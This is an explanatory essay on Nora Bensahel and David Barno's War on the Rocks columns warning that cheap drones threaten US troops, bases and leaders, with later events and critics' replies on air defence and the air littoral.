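# Nora Bensahel and David Barno on drones and US vulnerability to cheap autonomous weapons

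## The authors, their column and the first warnings of 2016

Nora Bensahel, a political scientist, and David Barno, a retired US Army lieutenant general, are American defence analysts who write together on how armed forces prepare for war. In a series of columns between 2016 and 2024, they warned that precise, cheap and increasingly autonomous weapons were spreading to US adversaries, and that American leaders, troops and bases had little protection against them. Most of the weapons they had in mind were drones, which are aircraft with no crew on board, steered by a person or a computer.

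The warnings went against recent American experience. *America Is Fighting the Wrong Drone War* (Ahmad and Clarke, 2026) says that for two decades, US drones hunting terrorists in the mountains of South Asia were the symbol of American military power. Drones have since become cheap, expendable and mass-produced, and Ahmad and Clarke think the United States, which pioneered them, is now badly placed for the kind that matters most.

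Bensahel earned a doctorate at Stanford and spent more than eleven years at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon. She then co-directed a defence programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's profile *Nora Bensahel*. Barno served thirty years as an infantry officer, Ranger and paratrooper and fought in the invasions of Grenada and Panama. In 2003 he set up a new headquarters in Kabul and took command of 20,000 US and coalition troops, according to the Reserve Forces Policy Board's *LTG (Ret) David W. Barno, USA*. Both now teach at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

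Their column, Strategic Outpost, appears at War on the Rocks, a website with the slogan "For insiders. By insiders." Its readers are officers, officials and analysts, and a typical column is about a thousand words of argument with a few recommendations. In 2016 it came out every third Tuesday; by 2024 it had become occasional. These are the columns that bear on drones:

- Early May 2016: *The Catastrophic Success of the U.S. Air Force*
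- 5 July 2016: *The U.S. Military's Protection Deficit Disorder*
- 17 April 2018: *The U.S. Military's Dangerous Embedded Assumptions*
- 2018: a column on war in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the current wave of digital and robotic technology
- 21 January 2020: *The Drone Beats of War*, on the killing of leaders by drone
- 2022: a column on what the US Army should learn from Ukraine
- 6 December 2023: *Learning from Real Wars: Gaza and Ukraine*
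- 7 March 2024: *Drones, the Air Littoral, and the Looming Irrelevance*, on the US Air Force

Neither author appears to have published anything on drones since. The latest column in War on the Rocks' list for Nora Bensahel is from 4 March 2025 and is about the military profession, but the list is incomplete and omits the March 2024 column. The Australian Army Research Centre lists Bensahel as its Keogh Chair for 2026 without giving a subject.

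### Kinds of drone and degrees of autonomy

The word "drone" covers machines whose prices differ by a factor of tens of thousands. The standard example of the most expensive kind, the large, reusable armed drone, is the American MQ-9 Reaper. It costs around $30 million, has a range of about 1,850 kilometres and can carry some 1,700 kilograms of weapons and equipment. A crew on the ground flies it and fires its missiles over a satellite link. It suits an air force that wants to watch and strike people who cannot shoot back. It is less suited to fighting an enemy with modern air defences, because it is slow, easy to see on radar and expensive to lose.

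A one-way attack drone, also called a "suicide" or "kamikaze" drone, destroys itself by flying into its target. The Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia now builds as well, carries about 50 kilograms of explosive and can reach targets more than 1,000 kilometres away. CNAS (2025) put the cost of Iranian-made drones at $50,000, and in their 2024 column Barno and Bensahel quoted an estimate by the defence analyst T.X. Hammes of about $30,000 for the Chinese Sunflower. Ukraine also uses one-way attack drones, and CNAS (2024) judged in a February report on the war that Ukraine could not hit targets deep inside Russia and Crimea without them.

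The small drones that hobbyists and film crews buy include camera quadcopters and first-person-view (FPV) drones. A camera quadcopter costs perhaps one to three thousand dollars and can watch a trench or drop a grenade into it. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, carries a kilogram or two of explosive and flies some 10 to 20 kilometres. Its pilot steers using video from the drone's camera and usually crashes it into the target. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output by 2025 at 4.5 million FPV drones a year.

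Longer-range drones cost more, so cost calculations from one war apply only partly to another. In a June report on a possible war over Taiwan, CNAS (2024) concluded that the United States would need drones with long range and considerable endurance in the Indo-Pacific, and that these would inevitably cost more than those used in Ukraine.

How much a drone does without a person is separate from its size. Under remote control, a pilot steers throughout, over a radio link or a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the aircraft. A defender can bring down a radio-controlled drone by jamming the link. In automated flight, the drone steers itself, typically towards coordinates entered before launch, but a person has still picked the target. Most long-range one-way drones work this way, and false satellite-navigation signals can send them off course. A drone chooses its target autonomously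 only when its software searches an area, sorts what the sensors detect and selects what to strike, without a person picking out that particular vehicle or soldier.

Many weapons combine remote piloting with autonomy. A pilot may mark a target and let software steer the last few hundred metres, so that jamming near the target no longer protects it. Electronic warfare pushed both armies in Ukraine towards this approach. According to an Australian Army Research Centre paper quoted in Defence Connect's *Australian Adaptability*, jamming and false signals drove rapid work on fibre-optic control, alternative navigation and "autonomy-assisted targeting" between 2024 and 2026.

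Drones form a swarm only if they coordinate with one another through software, however many there are. In Ukraine in early 2024, CNAS instead found "stacks", groups of drones with several operators who coordinated them over battle networks and ordinary communications. Both sides claimed to use artificial intelligence to help drones hit their targets, but CNAS thought this use was probably limited at that point.

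### The Air Force and the loss of practice

In the spring of 2016 Barno and Bensahel were giving little thought to this. General David Goldfein's nomination as the next Air Force chief of staff prompted their column on the service. The defence secretary announced the nomination on 26 April, according to Gibson in *Goldfein nominated as 21st CSAF*. The column opened with an anecdote in which a senior Air Force leader was describing plans for a new exercise against modern air defences and capable enemy fighters, and a retired officer replied, "Oh, you mean war?"

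Barno and Bensahel argued that easy victories had left the Air Force out of practice at fighting for control of the air. American airmen had fought hard for it over Europe, Korea and North Vietnam, where Soviet-supplied missiles, guns and fighters brought down hundreds of aircraft. After Vietnam they met nothing comparable. Air defences in Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999 and Iraq again in 2003 collapsed quickly. Barno and Bensahel counted no American warplane lost to enemy aircraft since at least 1991 and none lost to air defences since 2003, so a generation of pilots had flown in combat with accidents as the main danger. Meanwhile China, Russia and Iran were acquiring long-range missiles and electronic warfare and cyber attack capabilities to keep American aircraft out, and China and Russia were also acquiring stealth fighters.

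They asked the Air Force to move faster towards "unmanned and autonomous strike systems", hypersonic missiles, and swarms of cheap small drones that could overwhelm an enemy's air defences. They also wanted it to prepare for heavy losses, which they thought would be harder. They suggested bringing mothballed aircraft back into service, requalifying pilots on retired types, stockpiling precision munitions, and showing airmen *Twelve O'Clock High*, a film about American bomber crews in 1943, when few crewmen survived the 25 missions required to go home.

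The column mentions drones only as something for the Air Force to buy. It includes no enemy drones among the threats, so it would be a stretch to count it as an early warning about them. Barno and Bensahel did note that the Army had largely done away with its short-range air defences and for the first time relied entirely on the Air Force for protection from crewed aircraft. This mattered later because jet fighters are poorly suited to stopping a quadcopter a hundred metres above a platoon, and the Army had given up much of the equipment it might have adapted for the job. In 2024, Barno and Bensahel used the column to measure how much had changed, and conceded that Ukraine had sped up the military use of drones "in ways few of us could have predicted".

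### The neglect of protection

Barno and Bensahel turned to enemy drones two months later, in their column of 5 July. During fifteen years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon had worked hard to protect its people with vehicles that could survive roadside bombs and with better helmets and body armour. Over the same years, they argued, ground forces had lost much of their ability to survive heavier weapons. Nearly every mid-grade leader in the Army and Marine Corps had fought insurgents, but virtually none had been under sustained artillery fire or faced a guided missile or an air attack of any kind, and few had had their radios jammed. They thought the Pentagon's priorities had been right for those wars but would not suit the next ones.

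They listed a broad range of dangers: aircraft with long-range precision weapons; cruise missiles like those Russia had fired in Syria in late 2015; nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; and "low cost and miniature commercial drones", which non-state groups could now buy as easily as governments. They ranked artillery, rockets and missiles as the deadliest conventional threat of the day, but expected the threat from drones to grow. Over the next decade, they wrote, lethal swarms used against ground formations would be a danger "both real and unprecedented".

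Barno and Bensahel supported that forecast in two ways. They cited a count by New America, a Washington think tank, which found that 86 countries had some drone capability and that 19 of those had armed drones or were developing them. The count shows that the technology had spread among governments, but not how good or numerous the drones were, and it leaves out the non-state groups that worried Barno and Bensahel at least as much. They also argued that an unarmed drone can kill, because it can find a concentration of troops, a supply dump or a command post and direct massed artillery onto it. This second point has aged better. On that reasoning, an enemy with old artillery and a cheap camera drone is already dangerous, and counting only armed drones understates the problem.

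Bensahel and Barno first wanted soldiers to revive the habits Barno had learned as a lieutenant in the Cold War: digging foxholes with overhead cover, practising air defence with small arms, hiding lights and noise at night, and setting radio antennae well away from the command post so that an enemy who traced the signal would hit the wrong place. Camouflage and control of radio signals make troops harder for a drone to find. Foxholes are a more doubtful defence, because a drone, unlike a shell, can be steered around a corner and through an opening. Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, describe FPV drones diving into trenches, slipping through windows and entering the hatches of armoured vehicles, and conclude that the protection once given by cover and concealment is collapsing.

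They also wanted new equipment, under three headings:

- A mobile umbrella against rockets, shells and missiles. Israel's Iron Dome and the Army's own gun system for base defence already did this from fixed sites, and the next step was a version small enough to travel with every formation.
- Counter-drone defences, including friendly drones that would hunt enemy ones, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and electronic warfare.
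- Active protection for vehicles and aircraft, meaning devices that detect an incoming weapon and destroy it automatically. Russia had shown a tank with such a system in 2015, and no American armoured vehicle had one.

Barno and Bensahel wrote little about autonomy in their July 2016 column. The word "swarming" implies drones that coordinate by software, but they did not discuss how such drones would work or who would choose their targets, and the only automatic weapons they described were defensive. They also did not compare the price of a drone with the price of shooting one down, which later became central to the debate. They warned of the risk to soldiers and marines in the field, but not yet to presidents, generals or bases at home.

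### *Adaptation Under Fire*

In August 2020 Oxford University Press published Barno and Bensahel's book *Adaptation Under Fire: How Militaries Change in Wartime*, which supplies the theory behind their columns. Militaries have to prepare for future wars without knowing what they will look like, and they usually guess wrong. Reviewing the book for Diplomatic Courier in 2021, Joshua Huminski describes its main idea as an "adaptation gap" between the war planners predicted and the one that occurs. Barno and Bensahel distinguish innovation, which happens in peacetime with time and money to experiment, from adaptation, which happens during war. They examine adaptation in doctrine (the accepted way of fighting), technology and leadership.

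Their cases come mostly from Iraq and Afghanistan, and Huminski concludes from them that adaptation slows as it moves up the hierarchy. A colonel in Iraq and a special forces captain in Afghanistan changed their methods quickly, but Generals George Casey and David McKiernan, who commanded whole theatres, did not. The Army kept backing its own intelligence software when a commercial product from Palantir was available. Huminski quotes the line, "The commanders were at war, but the acquisition programs were not." The officers who wrote the new counterinsurgency manual had to work outside the chain of command.

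Huminski admires the book but has several complaints. The book has little about politics, although political leaders delayed a strategy against the insurgency in Iraq for years by refusing to admit that there was one. Organisational culture comes up as part of other topics, without a direct examination of it. The book also concentrates on the Army and Marines, leaving out the Air Force and Navy, where buying habits may be worst. The omission of the Air Force is awkward because it was the first service Bensahel and Barno criticised in their columns.

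If militaries nearly always misjudge the next war, as Barno and Bensahel argue, their own confident prediction about drone swarms also deserves some suspicion. Their best reply is that an army that adapts quickly does not need to predict the details correctly, and the fighting in Ukraine supports this. "No technical advantage proved enduring without continuous modification," according to the paper that Defence Connect quotes. If a new jammer or guidance method works only until the enemy finds a counter, buying the right drone solves the problem only briefly, and the lasting advantage belongs to whichever army can change its equipment, training and tactics fastest. Barno and Bensahel therefore treat drones as a test of institutions as much as of technology.

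Others were still making the same diagnosis in late 2026. In September Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* for the Council on Foreign Relations. He cited reports that American units had fared poorly against Ukrainian drone units in an exercise in Germany, and news that the Army would phase out a specialised drone unit. A month later the retired general David Petraeus praised the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command but said the armed forces still needed "urgent revolutionary institutional change", as Livingstone (2026) reported in *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war*.

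## The killing of leaders by drone

On 3 January 2020 an American drone fired missiles at two cars leaving Baghdad airport and killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's military operations abroad. Less than three weeks later, in *The Drone Beats of War*, Barno and Bensahel (2020) argued that the killing had made future enemies more likely to target American leaders, and that the country was not ready for this. They had already warned that troops in the field were poorly protected, and they now extended that warning to the people who command them.

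Barno and Bensahel thought the United States was losing its monopoly on targeted killing. For about twenty years, they wrote, it had been able to find and kill chosen individuals almost anywhere, because it combined precision weapons with a very effective intelligence system. It often used this ability against Taliban commanders and terrorists, and nobody could strike back in the same way. By 2016 eight other countries had carried out armed drone attacks, among them Iran, Pakistan and Nigeria. By 2019 Russia and two more had joined them, and by one estimate another 27 countries owned armed drones. An attacker might not need a large intelligence network, since phones, fitness trackers and other devices constantly reveal their owners' locations.

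Soleimani's death, on this account, gave adversaries a reason to hurry and an American precedent to cite. Barno and Bensahel thought enemies would "almost certainly" try to kill US officials in any future major war, and would probably do so in smaller conflicts too. The Secret Service guarded the president and vice president well, but protection fell away quickly below them. Cabinet members and service chiefs had bodyguards who could do little about a missile or a swarm of one-way attack drones, and most senior officials and officers had no security at all. They made four recommendations:

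- **Personal protection.** Officials should rethink their daily habits, especially when travelling. Less visible transport could replace the convoys of black SUVs, with decoys on several routes when the risk was high.
- **Hardened meeting places.** Anyone could find most offices and meeting rooms, and few had protection from the air. Even hardened command centres left people exposed at the entrances and on airfield aprons. After the Soleimani strike many bases tightened their gate checks, which left drivers sitting in long queues where a general would have been an easy target.
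- **Exercises in which commanders die.** Most war games kept senior commanders alive throughout. Removing them would test the plans for succession and give subordinates practice at taking over.
- **Decentralised command.** Under mission command, subordinates know what their commander wants to achieve and decide for themselves how to do it. Barno and Bensahel thought that a culture of compliance, and communications that let generals meddle in routine operations, had already weakened this principle. Reviving it might no longer be enough.

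### A costly drone and a large intelligence system

The Soleimani strike is weak evidence for the danger that Barno and Bensahel drew from it. Press reports identified the aircraft as a $30 million Reaper, and it was flying over a city where American forces already operated. Its crew also had to know when Soleimani would land and which car he would get into. The strike showed what the United States could do, which was not in doubt, but gave little evidence of what a militia could do with a quadcopter. The counts of countries are also weak evidence, because an air force that has bombed insurgents from a drone has not shown that it can find a particular minister.

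The monopoly was also less complete than the column suggests. In 1996 Russia killed the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev with missiles while he talked on a satellite phone, and in 2004 an Israeli helicopter killed Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. By 2020 the weapons had become cheaper. In *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use*, Doctor and Walsh (2021) cite an estimate of $15,000 or less for each of the larger drones that hit Saudi oil facilities in 2019, about as much as a suicide car bomb.

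Doctor and Walsh nonetheless thought much of the alarm about militants with drones was overdone. They looked mainly at Islamic State, Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthi movement in Yemen, which were among the few non-state groups known to have killed anyone with a drone. These groups used drones mostly to support their own ground forces and disrupt the enemy's, and seldom forced a government into concessions. This suggests that groups with drones usually have more pressing uses for them than assassination. It does not rule out an occasional assassination, because killing a leader is a different aim from coercing a government.

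### Precedent and retaliation

Adversaries already had the idea of killing leaders by drone before the Soleimani strike. Moreland (2025), in *Rogues with Robots*, recalls that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried in 1994 to murder a rival leader with a remote-controlled helicopter rigged to spray sarin. In August 2018 someone attacked the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, with two drones carrying explosives. The column mentions a targeted killing by a non-state group, probably meaning the Houthi drone attack on a military parade in January 2019 that killed the Yemeni government's intelligence chief. The American precedent may make it harder for Washington to rally other governments against such killings, but that is a smaller effect than prompting the killings would be.

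The claim about motive has held up much better. In 2022 US prosecutors charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with offering $300,000 for the murder of John Bolton, a former national security adviser. Iran had plenty of drones at the time. In September 2024 officials told Donald Trump that Iran had several teams in the US trying to kill him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drones over base where Rubio, Hegseth live raise security concerns* (2026). The officials had no evidence linking Iran to either of that year's attempts on Trump's life but could not rule out a connection.

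Barno and Bensahel argued that a committed enemy might think it worthwhile to kill an American cabinet member, especially if it could plausibly deny responsibility or was determined enough to accept the consequences. They accepted that such a strike would dangerously escalate any conflict, and fear of retaliation ought to restrain a government considering one.

Later events give this answer some support. Small drones make denial easier. Maduro blamed Colombia, others blamed Venezuelan dissidents, and some suspected that the government had staged the attack. Hezbollah, by contrast, openly claimed its drone attack on the Israeli prime minister's house in October 2024. Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader three weeks earlier, so the threat of retaliation was much less of a deterrent.

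The case of Iran in 2026 is harder to interpret. Israel and the United States killed Iran's supreme leader, and no known Iranian drone attack on a senior American followed. Iran may have held back for fear of something worse, but distance is a simpler explanation. Washington is some 10,000 kilometres from Tehran, far beyond the range of a Shahed, so an attack would have needed people and drones already in the United States.

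### Who attacked leaders, and with what

Drones feature in several attacks on leaders since 2018, but the deadliest attacks relied on other weapons.

| Date | Target | Attacker | Weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Nicolás Maduro, president of Venezuela | Disputed | Two satellite-guided drones with explosives | Unhurt |
| November 2021 | Mustafa al-Kadhimi, prime minister of Iraq | Nobody claimed it; suspicion fell on Iranian-backed militias | Small drones with explosives | Survived the attack on his home |
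| July 2023 | Oleg Tsokov, Russian general in occupied Ukraine | Ukraine | Cruise missile | Died |
| October 2024 | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel | Hezbollah | One-way attack drone from Lebanon | House damaged; he was away |
| December 2024 | Igor Kirillov, Russian general in Moscow | Ukraine | Bomb hidden in an electric scooter | Died |
| June 2025 | Amir Ali Hajizadeh and other Iranian commanders | Israel | Mainly missiles and bombs from jets | Died |
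| 28 February 2026 | Ali Khamenei, supreme leader of Iran, and senior commanders | Israel, in a joint operation with the United States | Missiles from fighter jets | Died |
| March 2026 | Other Iranian officials | Israel | Mainly missiles from jets and reusable drones | More than 250 dead, by Israel's count |

None of the three attacks with cheap drones on a president or prime minister killed its target. Moreland counts more than twenty high-profile assassination attempts by non-state armed groups between 2000 and 2024, over half of which succeeded. Three cases are too few for a fair comparison, and heads of government are unusually well guarded. The attacks in Iraq and Israel still support part of the column's warning, because cheap drones reached the homes of two prime ministers. A general or a deputy minister without guards would have been an easier target.

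Israel's campaign against Iran's leaders was much more effective, but few adversaries of the United States could copy it. Israeli officials described it in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). On 13 June 2025 Israeli forces redirected a strike in flight as Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' missile and drone force, moved from an office to a nearby apartment. ProPublica reported that Israel also lured senior Iranian officers to a bunker with a fake message about a meeting. Israeli jets then bombed the bunker. Khamenei died above ground in his compound in central Tehran, although there were tunnels and bunkers beneath it. Israeli drones played a large part in the killings that followed, but they could patrol over Iran only because Israel and the United States had crippled its air defences at the start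 of the war.

The figure of 250 dead officials comes from the Israeli military, and lists compiled from public reports include only about fifty names. The killings also did not achieve what Israel wanted. A month into the war, senior Israeli officials described the Iranian government as battered but stable, and more militant subordinates had often replaced the dead. Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the Inquirer that Israel had turned an occasional necessity into a strategy. An enemy considering a similar campaign against American leaders would have reason to doubt that it would work.

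### Phones, cameras and spies

Barno and Bensahel were right that personal devices would expose leaders. In 2025, Iran restricted bodyguards' use of mobile phones because it suspected Israel was using them to track leaders. Israeli officials said the restrictions hindered the tracking only for a while, because the guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. The guards' movements on camera also exposed the leaders they protected. Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and watched drivers and bodyguards arrive for work near Khamenei's compound, according to The Irish Times (2026).

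These methods did not replace a large intelligence network. Israel had the Mossad, its foreign spy agency, to recruit informants inside the Iranian government, and Unit 8200, its military eavesdropping service, to break into Iranian databases. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* explains why such organisations still matter. Anyone can watch many badly secured cameras over the internet, some without a password, but the cameras around an important target usually sit on a closed network that is hard to get into.

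Artificial intelligence may shift this balance. The Israeli officials said a new classified AI system searched the stolen data for clues to leaders' movements. Raz Zimmt, a former Unit 8200 officer who now directs research on Iran at an Israeli institute, said the data had always been there but had been impossible to process. If similar tools become cheap, attackers will need fewer analysts to sort the data, but they will still have to steal it.

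Less prominent people are easier to find. In July 2023 a gunman shot and killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, during his morning run in Krasnodar. Rzhitsky had posted his regular routes on the fitness app Strava, although nobody has shown that the killer used them. The case closely fits the column's point about fitness trackers, except that the killer used a pistol, not a drone.

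### American officials since 2020

No senior American official or general appears to have been attacked by a drone as of November 2026. The nearest known case is an alleged plot against a martial-arts event that President Trump attended at the White House in June 2026. Goudsward (2026), in *FBI says it thwarted plot to use drones, snipers*, reports the FBI's allegation that drones carrying explosives would hit the north side of the building and drive the crowd towards an exit, where snipers would shoot politicians and others. Police arrested five people, apparently motivated by domestic conspiracy theories, and the event took place without incident. The accused had not yet entered pleas when Goudsward wrote.

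Gunmen have come much closer. At a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, a rifle bullet grazed Trump's ear and an attendee died. The gunman had first flown a drone over the site for 11 minutes, which helped him find a position with a clear shot, according to a report quoted by Fortune (2026). Barno and Bensahel had described a similar use in 2016, when they argued that an unarmed drone could kill by directing artillery. In April 2026 another gunman tried to storm a press gala, according to Agence France-Presse's *5 arrested after FBI foils drone, sniper plot* (2026).

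Drones of unknown origin have also appeared near officials. During the 2024 campaign, they turned up at a Trump news conference in Los Angeles and along a motorcade route in Pennsylvania. One night in March 2026, during the war with Iran, several flew over Fort McNair, the Army base in Washington where the secretaries of state and defence live. Flying there is illegal, but the ban does not physically prevent it. In 2015, a quadcopter crashed into a tree on the White House lawn, despite a prohibited zone over central Washington that dates from 1938 (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

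The president's protection has improved most. The Secret Service expanded its counter-drone defences after the Butler shooting and now takes them on presidential trips, according to Straight Arrow's *The Secret Service has a new problem*. Binkley (2026) revealed in *Trump says his ballroom will house a drone port* that the agency also keeps small unarmed surveillance drones in four boxes on a Treasury building beside the White House. Trump wants to add a military drone port with armed aircraft on top of the new White House ballroom.

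Other changes are recent or incomplete. In April 2026 the Secret Service's director, Sean Curran, said the agency was looking at ways to physically destroy drones, "something that we haven't done before" (Nextgov, *Secret Service is embracing new solutions to combat malicious drones, director says*, 2026). Its deputy director later called drone swarms a "huge problem", which the agency had not yet solved (CBS News, *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"*). By November the Department of Homeland Security was testing weapons that physically destroy drones (Brest, *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options*, 2026). The agreement dividing responsibility for the president's safety abroad dates from 1991 and does not mention drones, according to Fortune.

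Protection for officials below the president has been mixed. A growing number have moved onto military bases around Washington, which have fences and guards. These moves also put several important people in one place, and the press had published the location of the Fort McNair quarters five months before the drones appeared. Fort McNair has less open ground around it than other bases in the area. In 2025, Trump withdrew government protection from Bolton and former secretary of state Mike Pompeo, whom Iran blamed for Soleimani's death.

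### Command after a commander's death

On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone struck what DefenseScoop (2026) calls a command centre in Kuwait and killed six US Army reservists. According to PBS, they belonged to a supply unit and were working in an undefended building like a shipping container. The dead were not senior commanders, but the strike fits the column's complaint that many headquarters lacked protection from the air. CBS News reported that the Pentagon has put the Army in charge of its counter-drone work.

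Better defences do not prepare an army to lose its commander, and the war in Ukraine has shown how heavy such losses can be. More than 250 senior Russian officers died in the first twenty months or so of the full-scale war, according to Michael Ferguson, a US Army captain, in The Hill's *Lessons for the US military from Ukraine and Israel*. Many had given away their positions by using phones and other devices. Ferguson does not break the deaths down by weapon, so the figure does not show how many were killed by drones. He quotes the analyst Jan Kallberg, who blamed "chatty micromanagers". Generals who keep calling subordinates give the enemy more signals to trace, so decentralised command, which lets them transmit less, also makes them harder to find. Barno and Bensahel did not spell out this benefit. Ferguson warned in 2023 that American forces still depended on constant video and voice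 links.

Iran's experience shows that an armed force can survive a decapitation strike, an attack intended to kill the enemy's leaders. Iran lost its supreme leader, defence minister, chief of the general staff and commander of the Revolutionary Guards in a single day, and it kept fighting. The Guards had reorganised into provincial commands in the late 2000s, partly so that they could carry on if they lost contact with Tehran. It is uncertain how much this helped in 2026, but Barno and Bensahel wanted the United States to make this kind of preparation.

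The column does not mention the risk that officers who can act without orders could widen a war. In a conflict with China or Russia, a president would want tight control over which targets American forces struck. Letting officers decide how their units move and defend themselves carries much less of this risk than letting them fire missiles at an enemy's territory. Exercises that remove commanders would help settle which decisions to delegate, because they would show which ones subordinates could take and which had to wait for a successor.

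## Troops and bases under attack from the air

In April 2018 Barno and Bensahel published a list of ten assumptions in American war planning that could be disastrous if false. Their historical example was the belief, common before the Second World War, that the bomber would always get through. In 1943 German defences shot down so many American bombers that the daylight raids stopped until long-range escort fighters arrived.

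One assumption that Barno and Bensahel questioned was that the United States could protect its ground forces from air attack. American troops had faced no serious attack from the air since the Korean War, because the Air Force had put every opposing air force out of action. Barno and Bensahel wrote that even if the United States had complete control of the air, the sky might still be full of long-range missiles, cheap quadcopters carrying explosives and "AI-empowered autonomous drone swarms". They asked how an army would manoeuvre under such constant attack. They compared a swarm to a malevolent version of the drone display at that year's Winter Olympics. The comparison made the technology seem more advanced than it was, because the display drones followed routes that programmers had written in advance and did not search for anything.

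Another assumption was that the Air Force could fight from bases under attack. During the Cold War its units had practised filling craters in runways, built hardened aircraft shelters and trained to work amid chemical contamination, but much of this had lapsed. Barno and Bensahel asked what would happen to a campaign if its air bases worked at 75, 50 or 25 per cent of their normal effectiveness. They did not mention drones in this discussion.

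### The air littoral

In *Learning from Real Wars* (December 2023), Barno and Bensahel predicted that the Air Force would probably not gain true control of the air in any future conflict, because cheap drones would fill the sky. Their evidence came from Ukraine, where drones watched and struck along the entire front, and from the Hamas attack of 7 October, which included drone strikes despite Israel's dominance of the air. They overstated the threat when they wrote that $200 drones were as deadly to troops as bombs from enemy fighters. A drone carrying a kilogram of explosive can kill soldiers in a trench, but a 200-kilogram bomb can bring down the building they are sheltering in.

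The contest they described takes place in the air littoral, a term adapted from the naval word for coastal waters. Bremer and Grieco (2021), in *The Air Littoral*, defined it as the airspace from the "coordinating altitude" down to the earth's surface. A force has to control this space to support operations on land and at sea, and can defend it from the air or from the surface. Commanders set the coordinating altitude to keep helicopters, drones and other low-flying aircraft apart from the jets above them, so it can change from one operation to another. Bremer and Grieco put it generally below 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres), while Barno and Bensahel wrote of "several thousand feet". Quadcopters rarely climb above a few hundred metres, so they usually stay below either limit, but a Shahed can fly above both.

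Maximilian Bremer, an Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco, a security scholar, took their main example from Mosul, where Iraqi forces fought Islamic State in 2016 and 2017. American jets flew unopposed while Islamic State used small commercial drones to drop explosives, killing or wounding dozens of Iraqi soldiers. The head of US special operations forces said the drones had nearly brought the offensive "to a screeching halt".

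Barno and Bensahel published "Drones, the Air Littoral, and the Looming Irrelevance of the U.S. Air Force" in March 2024. They now argued that masses of drones had taken command of the air above the modern battlefield from crewed aircraft. On 28 January a one-way attack drone had killed three US Army soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan with only limited defences against drones. Barno and Bensahel saw the attack as the end of almost 70 years in which American air superiority had protected US troops on every battlefield. They wrote that the US armed forces had no reliable protection against small drones, let alone against attacks on the scale seen in Ukraine.

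Bensahel and Barno thought the Air Force was "arguably doing the least" about cheap drones, because shooting them down did not fit its plans. It still intended to buy 1,763 F-35A fighters and fly them until 2070. The Army had reacted faster. It had just cancelled a reconnaissance helicopter after spending $2 billion on it, and had announced a rapid purchase of 600 Coyotes, small drones that hunt other drones.

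The two columns differ on why crewed aircraft play so small a part over Ukraine. In 2023, Barno and Bensahel wrote that it was mainly because ground-based air defences had become too deadly. On that account, drones were operating where missiles had kept jets out, and an air force that could destroy the missiles could bring its jets back. Mosul is better evidence for their case, because drones appeared there even though jets could fly with complete freedom.

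### Clifford Lucas's reply

Two months later, Lucas (2024) answered Bensahel and Barno on the same website in *The Drone Dilemma and the U.S. Air Force*. Lucas, an Air Force special operations aviator, opened with a Scud ballistic missile that ended American troops' long safety from aerial attack. It hit Saudi Arabia on 25 February 1991 and killed 27 Americans by Lucas's count, or 28 by the usual one. Like the drone at Tower 22, the missile was launched from the ground and killed American troops in the Middle East, so if a one-way drone could end the record, the missile had already ended it 33 years earlier.

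Lucas's case depends on grouping one-way drones with missiles. An enemy launches both from the surface at surface targets, and defenders have to tell from their sensors which is coming. American fighters were shooting down drones over the Red Sea, but their first responsibility was enemy aircraft. Defending against missiles and rockets was mainly the job of Army ground units. In 1956 the defence secretary had made the Army responsible for defending particular places, known as point defence, and the Air Force for defending wider areas. The two services have argued about the boundary ever since.

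Lucas also thought Barno and Bensahel expected too much of air superiority. Military doctrine measures control of the air by how much the enemy can interfere with a force's operations. Such control is often temporary, and Lucas considered it unrealistic to expect that no attack would ever get through.

Lucas conceded that drones in the air littoral were a real dilemma and that the old division of labour might no longer suit an era of drone swarms. But Lucas wanted the services to work out affordable defences together rather than reinvent the Air Force.

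The official definition of air superiority undermines both sides' claims about the record. It requires freedom from "prohibitive interference from air and missile threats", as Bremer and Grieco quote it, so Scuds and drones both count. Neither the 1991 attack nor the 2024 one came close to stopping American operations, so by this definition the United States kept its air superiority both times, even though soldiers died. The column is therefore right that controlling the upper sky does not protect troops from what flies below it. Its complaint about lagging defences also stands, since Lucas did not dispute it. Its charge against the Air Force is weaker. If point defence is the Army's job, much of the responsibility for places like Tower 22 lies with the Army, which had largely given up its short-range air defences, as Barno and Bensahel noted in 2016.

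The comparison with missiles fits a Shahed much better than a quadcopter, because a quadcopter can hover over a trench, send back pictures and return the next day.

### Replies in an Air Force journal

In autumn 2024 the Air Force's journal *Æther* devoted an issue to the air littoral. In *Airpower at Any Scale*, General James Slife, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, accepted that the service could no longer make its 70-year claim after Tower 22. He recalled that the US Navy had studied aviation for years before Pearl Harbor forced it to put carriers ahead of battleships, and asked airmen, "Is this our battleship moment?" His answer was milder than the column's. He wrote that small drones could attack supply lines, support troops and suppress air defences, all traditional Air Force missions, but would complement crewed aircraft rather than replace them.

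In *Beyond Air Superiority*, Air Force intelligence officer Michael Kreuzer called the Tower 22 attack the first loss of US ground troops to an enemy airstrike in nearly 70 years, "excluding missile attacks". Lucas refused to make that exception. Kreuzer disputed the doctrine that an air force must win control of the air before it can do anything useful there. Conventional offensives probably need air superiority, but a defender may only have to deny it to the enemy. Kreuzer also warned that if the Air Force left low-altitude airspace to others, critics could more easily question the need for a separate air force.

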